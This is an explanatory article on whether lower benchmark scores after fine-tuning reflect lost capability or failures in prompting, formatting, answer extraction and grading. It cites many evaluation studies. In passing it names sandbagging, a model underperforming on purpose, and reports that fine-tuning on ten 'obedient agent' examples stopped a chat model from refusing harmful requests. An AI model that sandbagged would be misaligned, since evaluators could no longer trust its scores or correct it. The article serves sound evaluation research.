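# Telling capability loss from elicitation failure in fine-tuned language models

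## What a lower score after fine-tuning can mean

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies or legal questions paired with legal analysis. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Companies fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, decline harmful requests or work in a specialty. The models usually get better at whatever the examples covered, but they often score lower on tests of other things.

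Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on a mathematics test. Its developer fine-tunes it on legal documents, runs the same test again and counts 50 correct answers. The legal training may have reduced the model's mathematical ability. The score could also have dropped because the test no longer elicits the model's answers or no longer scores them correctly, even though the fine-tuned model can still do everything it could before.

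Real drops can be much larger. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that a Qwen model fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, after it was fine-tuned on medical exam questions. The lower score could equally mean that the model has lost its ability to do arithmetic or that it now answers every question with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

### From an output to a score

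A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that every benchmark relies on one particular idea of what success at an ability looks like, so what it measures always differs somewhat from the ability people care about.

The evaluation harness, the software that runs a benchmark, first builds a prompt from each question, sometimes adding instructions or a few worked examples. For a model tuned for conversation, it also applies a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The harness then either compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, without generating text, or lets the model write a reply. If the model writes a reply, the harness has to find the answer in it, often by searching for a set phrase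 such as "The answer is". Finally, a grader marks the extracted answer by matching it exactly against a key, running tests on code, or having another language model judge it.

Each of these steps can change the score while the weights stay the same. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes probability scoring as the standard for models not yet fine-tuned, which could not always answer in a clean format, and written answers as the standard for fine-tuned models since about 2024. A developer who follows both standards therefore changes the test after fine-tuning the model.

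### Where the 20 points may have gone

The model may have lost the capability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation, catastrophic forgetting. Each training step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the model's error on the new material and η sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't include error on the old material, so nothing in it keeps that error from rising. This shows only that the error can rise, which the lower score already indicates. It doesn't support the guide's conclusion that training has destroyed the old knowledge and that only retraining can recover it.

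A lower score can also mean that the model still stores the knowledge but no longer retrieves it when asked the usual question. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities, and other work in which brief training on a few old examples restored them, a pattern called spurious forgetting. A single accuracy measurement cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge.

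The tuned model may also go about the problem in a way that serves it badly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The prompt asked for step-by-step work both times. In March that request was worth 24.4 points; in June it was worth almost nothing, because the model had stopped writing out steps. (OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed between the versions, so this is not a clean experiment on fine-tuning.)

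The same comparison shows two other causes of a lower score. One is format failure, where the harness rejects a right answer because of its form. GPT-4's score on coding problems fell from 52% to 10%, but rose to 70% when Chen and colleagues removed the non-code text around the programs. The other is refusal, which a harness that expects an answer will usually mark as an error. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered dropped from 97.6% to 22.1%. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

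These causes can act together and can even have opposite effects on a score. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on mathematics and tested on problems with extra conditions, such as writing only in lowercase. Its share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while its strict instruction-following score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A harness that gave credit only to replies meeting every condition could have recorded a decline in mathematics even though the model had improved.

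Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tried to measure the causes separately. They fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical material and sorted their tests into what a model can do, what it will do by default, and how reliably it follows a required protocol. After instruction training on the legal data, the Llama models lost 4.3% of their earlier score on knowledge and skills, 9.2% on following an output format, and 17.5% on willingness to attempt underspecified requests. The sorting is useful but imperfect, because the "can do" group still relies mostly on ordinary benchmark accuracy, which format failures and refusals also lower.

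*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found most of the damage from fine-tuning in tests where the model has to write its answer. This result is similarly ambiguous, because although it suggests trouble producing a valid reply more than missing knowledge, written tests also require long chains of correct steps, and the model may have become worse at those.

### How much of the drop could be chance

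A different set of 100 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a score p on n questions a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). In the example that is 4.6 points for the untuned model and 5.0 for the tuned one. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be

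√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 points. The drop is nearly three times that, so chance in the choice of questions is a poor explanation. Its size is still vague: the 95% interval runs from about 7 points to about 33.

The developer gave both models the same questions, however, so comparing their answers question by question gives a more precise estimate. If b of the n questions are lost after fine-tuning and c are gained, the standard error becomes √(b + c − (b−c)²/n)/n. For example, if the tuned model misses 25 questions that the untuned model answered correctly, and correctly answers 5 that the untuned model missed, the standard error is 5.1 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) builds an exact test on the same counts. The 70 questions on which the models agree don't show which model is better. If nothing had really changed,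 each of the other 30 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and 25 or more losses would occur about once in 6,000 tries. Kübler and colleagues designed the test for models altered to run more efficiently, but the arithmetic is the same for fine-tuning.

Detecting a smaller drop in score takes more test questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, an evaluator needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

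Scores also vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several replies per question makes the result considerably more precise. Lambert found that scores on most benchmarks had a standard deviation between about 0.2 and 1.5 points across repeated runs of 14 models.

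Published error bars may still be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the unpaired figure of 6.8, the true standard error would be roughly 11 to 17 points, and even a 20-point drop on 100 questions would not be clearly distinguishable from noise. A drop that does pass the test shows only that the scores really differ, and erased knowledge, refusals or a faulty search phrase can each cause such a difference.

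### How much help counts as asking

A model's performance is what it does in one test, while its capability is what it can do under some reasonable way of asking. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's competence from its expression on a particular occasion. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show a capability, including prompts, worked examples, tools, repeated sampling and further training. An elicitation failure occurs when a model has a capability but scores low because the test did not draw it out or record it.

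The word "reasonable" in that definition of capability is hard to pin down. According to Harding and Sharadin, practitioners mostly use a generous rule, under which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. They object that this rule counts coincidences as capabilities. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. They would count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, and they propose checking that the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A prompt that brought the tuned model's score back to 70 would have to pass that check before it was strong evidence that the model still had the capability.

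The evaluator still has to decide how much help to allow. Rewording the question seems harmless. Worked examples show the model the form of an answer, but may also teach it the method. Scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and memory that engineers build around a model, can greatly change the score. Lambert cites one puzzle environment where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without scaffolding and 97.1% with a hand-built version. More training is the most extreme form of help, and with enough of it the tuned model could learn the mathematics again from scratch.

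*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Evaluators who use a short burst of training as a probe also count capabilities that this training brings out as latent. The right amount of help depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A hospital that will run the model behind one fixed prompt needs to know what it does with that prompt. Someone worried about misuse has to consider users who will try thousands of prompts or retrain the model themselves. In either case, both models must get the same help, or a difference in their scores may reflect the difference in help.

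Repeated sampling is a form of help with its own standard measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is right, averaged over the questions. Lambert sets out the usual way to estimate it: draw m answers to each question, with m at least k, count the s correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(m−s, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from m. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. If the tuned model scores 50 on single attempts but nearly matches the untuned model when both get ten, many of the missing answers are still within its reach and have only become less likely.

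A high pass@k can also come from luck. On four-option questions, pure guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success on it exceeds a set threshold. This excludes lucky guesses, but someone has to choose the threshold.

### Two opposite mistakes

An evaluator can conclude that a model has lost a capability when it hasn't. This may have happened with the GPT-4 comparison. Its first version tested the models only on prime numbers, and many readers took the falling score as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported a follow-up test on 500 composite numbers, none with a factor below 30. The March model called almost everything prime and the June model called almost everything composite, so on this evidence neither could test for primes,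 and the June model had not lost that ability. Chen and colleagues later added composites to their test, and the score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But they drew these from all composites in a range, and roughly four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them far easier to recognize. The two results are compatible, because the March model may have been able to recognize easy composites but not hard ones.

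A developer who mistakes an elicitation failure for capability loss may discard a good model or repair one that was not broken. Thede and colleagues tried two common repairs, blending the tuned weights with the old ones and limiting how far training can move the weights. Both reduced the losses but also removed some of the legal skill the training was meant to add. If the score fell only because of the phrase the harness searches for, the developer loses that skill for no benefit. If the capability is dangerous, the mistake can harm the public, because the developer may release a model as harmless when it is not.

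The opposite mistake is to declare a lost capability intact, perhaps because the model passed pass@k by chance or the prompt revealed the answers. Users then rely on a model that fails them, and the developer keeps rewriting prompts when the model needs training. If the capability is dangerous, the mistake leads to needless restriction of a model that has become safer. Users can be worse off even when the evaluator is right. As *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* observes, a product built on last month's prompts still breaks if the capability survives but now needs different prompts.

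## Answers lost to format and scoring

When a model's score falls from 70 to 50 after fine-tuning, the scoring is the easiest thing to check, because an evaluator can rescore saved outputs without running either model again. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept models' weights fixed and changed one harness setting at a time. The prompt layout, the order of the worked examples, the length limit and the rule for extracting the answer could each change a score by more than 30 points.

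A flawed setting distorts a before-and-after comparison only if it affects the two models differently. Fine-tuning makes that likely because it changes how long a model's replies are, how it words its answers and which prompt layout it handles best. A harness that suited the untuned model may therefore not suit the tuned one.

### Prompt layout and answer probabilities

Adding a chat template can raise or lower a model's score. It lowered accuracy for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), removing the template raised a model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from 41.5% to 46.0%, but lowered its score on GSM8K. It also changed which GSM8K questions the model got right at least as much as compressing the model did. A developer who turns a plain text predictor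 into a chat model therefore has no neutral format for comparing the two, but testing each with and without the template shows how much of a drop in score depends on the template.

Probability scoring can also fail because it usually looks only at the letters A, B, C and D at the start of the reply. Verma gave Qwen3-14B 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers and 75.8% under conventional probability scoring without a chat template. With the template, scoring the first letter gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the harness read probabilities at a position where the model did not reliably put its letter. A similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no single correction works for all models.

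Sometimes the letter itself is the obstacle. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, report that many small models, and models without instruction training, can pick out the text of the right answer but not produce its label. (They propose training such models on other multiple-choice questions before testing them.)

### Replies cut short

Every harness limits the length of a reply in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems under different limits. The model scored 0.08% with 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. Limits in between are more misleading because they give plausible scores. At 256 tokens the model scored 51.55%, which looks like the result of a mediocre model, but 59.2% of its replies had hit the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 did not improve the score.

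A token limit is more likely to cut off answers when fine-tuning makes replies longer. A model that learns to reason before answering can use all its tokens on the reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% in one of Verma's experiments with reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit. In another, it scored 27.2% on problems where it normally scores about 92%, again because reasoning mode had been left on by mistake. Verma noticed only because the score was impossibly low, so a smaller fall, such as from 70% to 50%, could have gone unnoticed.

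Token limits also cut off answers from models fine-tuned for a specialty. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes models trained to list the medical terms in a text. Under a 900-token limit, 9,449 of 11,691 outputs (81%) contained a complete list. With larger limits, 99% did. Evaluators can fix this by counting how many of each model's replies reach the limit and raising it until almost none do. This count slightly overstates the number of lost answers, since some replies give the answer before reaching the limit.

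### Finding the answer in the text

Verma scored the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K replies with three plausible rules for locating the answer. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. A scoring rule can therefore miss right answers and can also extract an answer the model did not give.

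These errors can look very much like a real experimental effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint makes models answer wrongly. At first, 154 of 400 replies were scored as correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had required the marker, but the parser treated it as part of the answer. After the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 replies were scored as correct. The hint had changed only how often the models included the marker. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model appear to lose a capability by changing how it formats its answers.

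Stronger models also lose points when a parser misses their answers. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test built on linguistics puzzles, better parsing raised a Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. Parsing failure rates can also differ widely within a model family. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, search patterns found no answer in 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model but found one in every reply from a larger EuroLLM model.

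In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) checked automatic answer extraction against human readers. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 questions in a corrected version of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. Four annotators then read 1,000 replies and recorded the answer the model intended in each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and has a maximum of 100 here.

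| Method | No format request | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Extraction model (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human annotators | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

People had little trouble with any of the prompts. The automatic methods did well when the model had to follow a fixed format and worse when it could write freely, though models tended to answer best when writing freely. With step-by-step reasoning, the search patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies overall and 11.3% of replies to science and mathematics questions. The models' average score with step-by-step reasoning was 57.6% using the search patterns and 60.3% using the extraction model, a language model trained to find answers in text. Reasoning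 beat the fixed format by 1.3 points when scored with the patterns and by 3.6 points with the extraction model, so an evaluator using search patterns could overlook much of the benefit of training a model to explain its work.

The extraction model also has a weakness that could hide a real loss. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one answer and whose last line gave another. Under the annotators' rule, such replies had no valid answer, but the extraction model marked only 1.9% of them that way. They also gave it ambiguous replies that settled on no option. With one such prompt on ARC-Challenge, it supplied an answer 60% of the time, and 84% of those answers were correct, apparently because it was solving the questions itself. If a tuned model had lost the ability to answer, an extractor like this could fill in some of the missing answers.

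Training can also make a model better at putting its answer where the harness looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers in mathematics. Many public harnesses extract the final answer from a box command, the notation used for mathematical solutions. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, such harnesses showed an average gain of 22.5 points for four pairs of models. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a rule that accepted an answer in a box or in a sentence, the gain shrank to 4.0 points. About 82% of the reported improvement came from a change in where the models wrote their answers.

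That rule was Lyu's own, so two language models also read a sample of the replies, with a third to settle disagreements. They were not shown the answer key or which model had written each reply, and their readings put the figure at 77%. For a pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters each, it was about 2%, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. The choice of harness could make the same training look like a large improvement or a total collapse. A harness that also picked up letters in ordinary text reported less of the false gain, while another public harness, which looked for a line beginning "Answer:", gave the trained models exactly 0% in most of its readable comparisons outside mathematics.

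Changing the prompt is a less direct check than rescoring, because it changes the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first found a 3.0-point loss in commonsense, present in all 12 of its fine-tuned models. A second run on the same 300 questions, with a prompt that requested only a letter, showed a 1.7-point gain instead, and the paper withdrew the claim of a loss. This is good evidence against a general loss of commonsense, though the models may still have become worse at reasoning at length about commonsense questions. The letter-only prompt was no use for logic questions, where it lowered the untuned model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

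*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Australian clinical policy, used an exact-match rule that rejected answers such as "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb". After its developers changed nine of the questions to multiple choice, one class of failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16. The models may have known the answers but worded them differently, or the options may have made the questions easier.

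### Strict templates

Programs that act on a model's output often require a strict template, such as JSON, which puts each value in a labelled field. A harness can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it by blocking, at every step, any token that would break the notation. Verma tested the two methods separately on 200 GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% when it answered freely, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when the harness enforced it. Qwen3-8B scored 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9% under the same three conditions.

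Llama's result suggests that enforcing a format is not a good way to find out what a model knows, even though it removes format failures. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found the same thing in small models, where enforcing a template raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share with the right answer from 19.7% to 11.0%. In *The Format Tax* (2026), models scored 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when asked for a format and 55.7% when forced into it. Format errors don't explain this drop, because the paper counted right answers whether or not the template was correct. Saved free-text replies are therefore better evidence of what a model knows than new replies forced into a valid format.

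Format failures can also hide other errors until fine-tuning fixes the format. In *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026), training a model to call software tools cut its unparseable outputs from 80.7% to 0.76%. Calls to nonexistent tools rose from 0.04% to 24.7%, and calls to the wrong function from 3.3% to 23.6%. These increases don't show that training made the model worse at choosing tools, because it had rarely produced a checkable call before training.

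### Graders and broken replies

A language model that grades other models' replies can misjudge text unlike anything in its training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on several harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the tasks, ARC and a set of true-or-false questions, call for one-letter or one-word answers, and some of the models tuned on them kept answering that way whatever the question.

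The grader, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies unsafe. After training on ARC, the share of replies marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, while its accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. A Llama model answered a request for help destroying murder evidence with the single word "FALSE", and the grader marked the reply unsafe even though it would teach a user nothing dangerous.

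Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the grader mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety. They did not test whether another prompt would bring back full sentences, so their data don't show how severe the lack of capability was. They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference model, and it tends to rise when replies stop making sense. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) adds a second, separately trained grader to judge whether the reply carries out the harmful request.

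### Counting the unreadable answers

All of these failures leave the evaluator with some outputs that the harness could not read. If a harness marks them wrong, then

score = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers.

Suppose the tuned model produces 100 outputs, of which 50 are right, 20 are wrong and 30 are unreadable. Its reported score of 50% is the share of outputs that are readable (70%) multiplied by the accuracy among them (50/70, or 71%). The untuned model scored 70%, so judging by the 71%, fine-tuning seems to have done no harm.

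It shows this only if the unreadable outputs would have been right as often as the readable ones, and they may well not have been. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, which are the most likely to hit the length limit. The true figure is 50% if all 30 unreadable outputs are wrong and 80% if all 30 are right. In general, the true accuracy lies between the reported score and that score plus the unreadable share, provided the harness parsed the other outputs correctly.

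Published studies treat unreadable answers in opposite ways. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, which does little harm there because the harness could read 99.9% of all answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. In the example, excluding them gives a score of 71% and counting them as wrong gives 50%, so this choice alone determines whether the model appears to have lost capability.

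Reading the 30 outputs shows whether the loss is real. If 22 of them contain the right answer, the tuned model's accuracy is 72% and there is no loss to explain. If only 4 do, its accuracy is 54%, a real loss of 16 points, which is more than twice the standard error even under the less precise formula for separate sets of questions.

As in Lyu's check, the reader should not know which model wrote which output. The reader should also go through the untuned model's failures, because its 70% may be too low as well. It also helps to include a sample of the outputs in which the harness found an answer, to catch numbers taken from the middle of the working. The comparison can be unfair even when both models have the same number of unreadable outputs. Lyu's rule found no answer about equally often before and after training, but when language-model readers recovered answers from those outputs, the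 trained models' answers were more often right.

When an output contains no answer to recover, an evaluator can ask the model to state its final answer again, as *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that making one small model continue straight to an answer on GSM8K recovered 63.5% of a set of cases, while two full rounds of revision recovered 19.2%. But the new answer is a new attempt, which may succeed by luck, so evaluators should report these recoveries separately from answers that were in the original text.

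### Correcting for guessing

Comparing formats raises another problem, because some formats reward guessing. A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on four-option questions and close to 0% on questions where it has to write a number. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, therefore use a chance-corrected score:

(accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance),

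where the intact accuracy is the model's accuracy before the change. A value of 1 means that the model has kept everything, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing.

A drop in accuracy from 70% to 50% is a considerably larger loss on four-option questions than on written answers, once chance is subtracted. On written answers, where chance is zero, the model keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its original performance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, it keeps (50 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 56%.

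The correction is unreliable if the untuned model was already close to chance, because the denominator is then tiny and the result unstable. The formula also assumes that a model with no knowledge still picks one of the options. An unreadable output scores zero, so format failures can push a score below chance, as with the 21.1% that Verma recorded. A score well below chance usually indicates a problem with the format or the scoring.

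### Which formats fail first

Wang and Bagci used this score to measure how much answer format matters when a model deteriorates. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use. Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights that seem unimportant, and GPTQ stores weights less precisely. The models then attempted 16 short-answer tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities and school science, each in four formats.

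The chance-corrected score in each case was roughly e^(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format. The table gives the typical fragility of each format relative to choosing from a list.

| Format | What the model has to do | Random damage | Compression | Random damage, content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Give the right option the highest probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
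| Answer | Write the bare answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 |
| JSON | Write the answer in a JSON field | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.64 |
| Twice | Write the answer twice, with a comma between | 8 | 6.5 | 1.93 |

These differences compound. Random damage that leaves a model with 90% of its score when it chooses from a list would leave it with about 43% (0.9 to the eighth power) when it has to write the answer twice. The same damage would therefore look severe on a strict harness but minor on one that only compares options.

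Most of that gap came from the template. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of failed outputs in the Twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. When a model failed in this format, it could give the bare answer to the same question 69% of the time, while the reverse happened in only 1 to 4% of cases. The 79% is somewhat inflated, because for many tasks the content rule accepted the right answer anywhere in the output, even beside a wrong one. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations for why Twice was more fragile than JSON, which has more symbols to get right, but all four failed.

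Function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program to run, gave a similar result. Of the errors caused by damage, 68.4% were format failures, and 77.4% of those named the right function with the right arguments, so about half of these errors were correct in content. Strict scoring made the task look 2.3 times as fragile as content scoring did.

Task and format also affected fragility nearly independently. A harder format made every task more fragile by about the same factor, so the order of the tasks stayed largely unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the sum of a task effect and a format effect explained a median of 89% of the variation in fragility. An evaluator can therefore rank losses across tasks within a single format, but comparing arithmetic in JSON with history as multiple choice mixes the two effects.

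Wang and Bagci then audited 20 earlier studies of damaged models. They could recompute 13 rankings of which tasks were most affected. In nine of these, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after chance correction or a comparison within one format. In one study, longer inputs had lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, so arithmetic seemed more affected. After correction, the model had lost 48% of its performance on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. One of the few fine-tuning studies in the audit compared several kinds of forgetting. Its published ranking held for only two of the five model series, and after chance correction domain knowledge showed the largest loss, though scores for it had started near chance.

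Wang and Bagci damaged their models with compression and noise, not fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes weights in a particular direction and can teach a format as easily as disrupt one, so JSON might well be the easiest format for a model tuned on it. The order of the tasks also held less well for long-form work such as step-by-step mathematics and programming, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place. The method of scoring content and template separately carries over to fine-tuning, but the size of the format effect has to be measured again for each tuned model.

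Their results also show that format sensitivity is more than a scoring artefact. When they ignored the template and scored only the content, writing an answer was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing one, and the gap appeared in all eight models. Its size depends partly on the correction for guessing. When they assumed that written answers are never right by luck, writing was more fragile in only five of the eight. Still, a damaged model can often recognize an answer that it can no longer write, and rescoring cannot recover an answer that is missing from its written replies.

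## Knowledge and reasoning that survive but go unused

Fine-tuning can hide a fact without erasing it. The fact is hidden if the weights still favor the right answer over the wrong ones but the usual question no longer brings it out, and erased if nothing left in the weights favors the right answer. The psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone made the same distinction for human memory in 1966, separating the information a person has stored from the information that person can retrieve at a given moment.

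Abilities can be hidden for reasons other than fine-tuning. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss "auxiliary factors", causes of failure that lie outside the ability a test is meant to measure. In one of their examples, other researchers trained small models to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The models formed a general method for adding, but their scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the answers they had memorized.

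An evaluator rarely knows exactly which facts a model has stored from ordinary text, or whether later training taught them again. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the facts.

### Facts that came back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The city of work depended on the employer. The other attributes were random and independent, so knowing one person's details gave almost no help in guessing another's.

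They trained a randomly initialized model on short biographies of 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about people from the same group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This second stage, which they call Task 0, taught the model to produce facts it already stored when asked, and added no new ones. Task 1 used the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training data, so the model had to learn the facts about them as well.

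Accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on Task 1. To test whether the model had lost the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from many points in training, trained each for one pass over half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half, which concerned different people. This training could not have taught a copy the facts about those people, so if it had lost them, its accuracy would have stayed close to zero. After this training, copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of Task 1 still scored 96%.

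The recovery training used half of Task 0, which comes to at least 150,000 questions, since the task covered at least 50,000 people with six questions each. The amount matters little in this experiment because the facts about one person can't be worked out from the facts about another. It would matter a great deal for arithmetic, where practice on some problems improves performance on others.

The published curves also use different measures. The curve that falls to 10% shows the average probability of the right answer's first token, while the recovery curve shows the share of answers that were fully correct. A model can give the right token a probability of only 40% and still choose it every time, so the first measure can exaggerate a fall. But the gap of about 85 points seems to be real, because a separate table lists accuracy on the old task as 11.2% after Task 1, and the paper's default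 measure is a full match.

The model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, so there was not much to recover. Lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, delayed the collapse from about 200 steps into training to about 1,000 but did not prevent it. The collapse was therefore not just a brief instability at the start of training.

Evidence from ordinary language models is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a test set. After they trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, it refused none of the requests. After training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused about 99%. The model may have kept its original tendency to refuse without using it, but refusing is also simple enough that ten examples might have taught it to refuse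 again.

Another of their models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 84.3% to 8.8% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions after mathematics training at a high learning rate. Guessing would give about 50%, so the evaluation harness probably caused much of the drop by failing to parse replies. When trained at a quarter of that learning rate, the model still scored 78.7%.

### What "task alignment" means

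Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse as a loss of task alignment, by which they mean a model's ability to apply the knowledge it has to a particular task. They write the idea as a sum:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge.

Losing task alignment is different from losing familiarity with a question format. Throughout Task 1, the model still answered questions in the old format, and its answers about the new people were almost perfect. It lost some part of the process that retrieves stored facts from an old person's name.

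The changes in the weights give some idea of where that part lies. Early in Task 1, the changes that reduced error on the new questions increased it on the old ones, and they affected much the same combinations of weights as training on Task 0 had. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps mainly undid the Task 0 training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lower layers, which process the text first.

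Freezing some of the lower layers during Task 1 raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%. So the lower layers matter, but with some of them frozen the model still got more than half of the old questions wrong, even though the recovery test indicates that it retained nearly all of the facts.

Describing performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge is a loose summary, not a measurement model. If accuracy after recovery training measures knowledge, then performance and knowledge were both close to 100 before Task 1, so alignment was about 0. After Task 1, performance was 11 and knowledge was 96, so alignment was −85. The sum also implies that a model with good alignment and no knowledge would score some points, although it could answer questions correctly only by luck.

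A product would make more sense, because performance would then be zero whenever either factor was zero. It would still not be a measurement, because Zheng and colleagues have no way to measure alignment separately from the gap between performance and recovered performance. The equation would therefore hold whatever the experiment found. A measurement model would have to make predictions that could fail. For example, an alignment value estimated from questions about birthdays might have to be used to predict the score on questions about employers.

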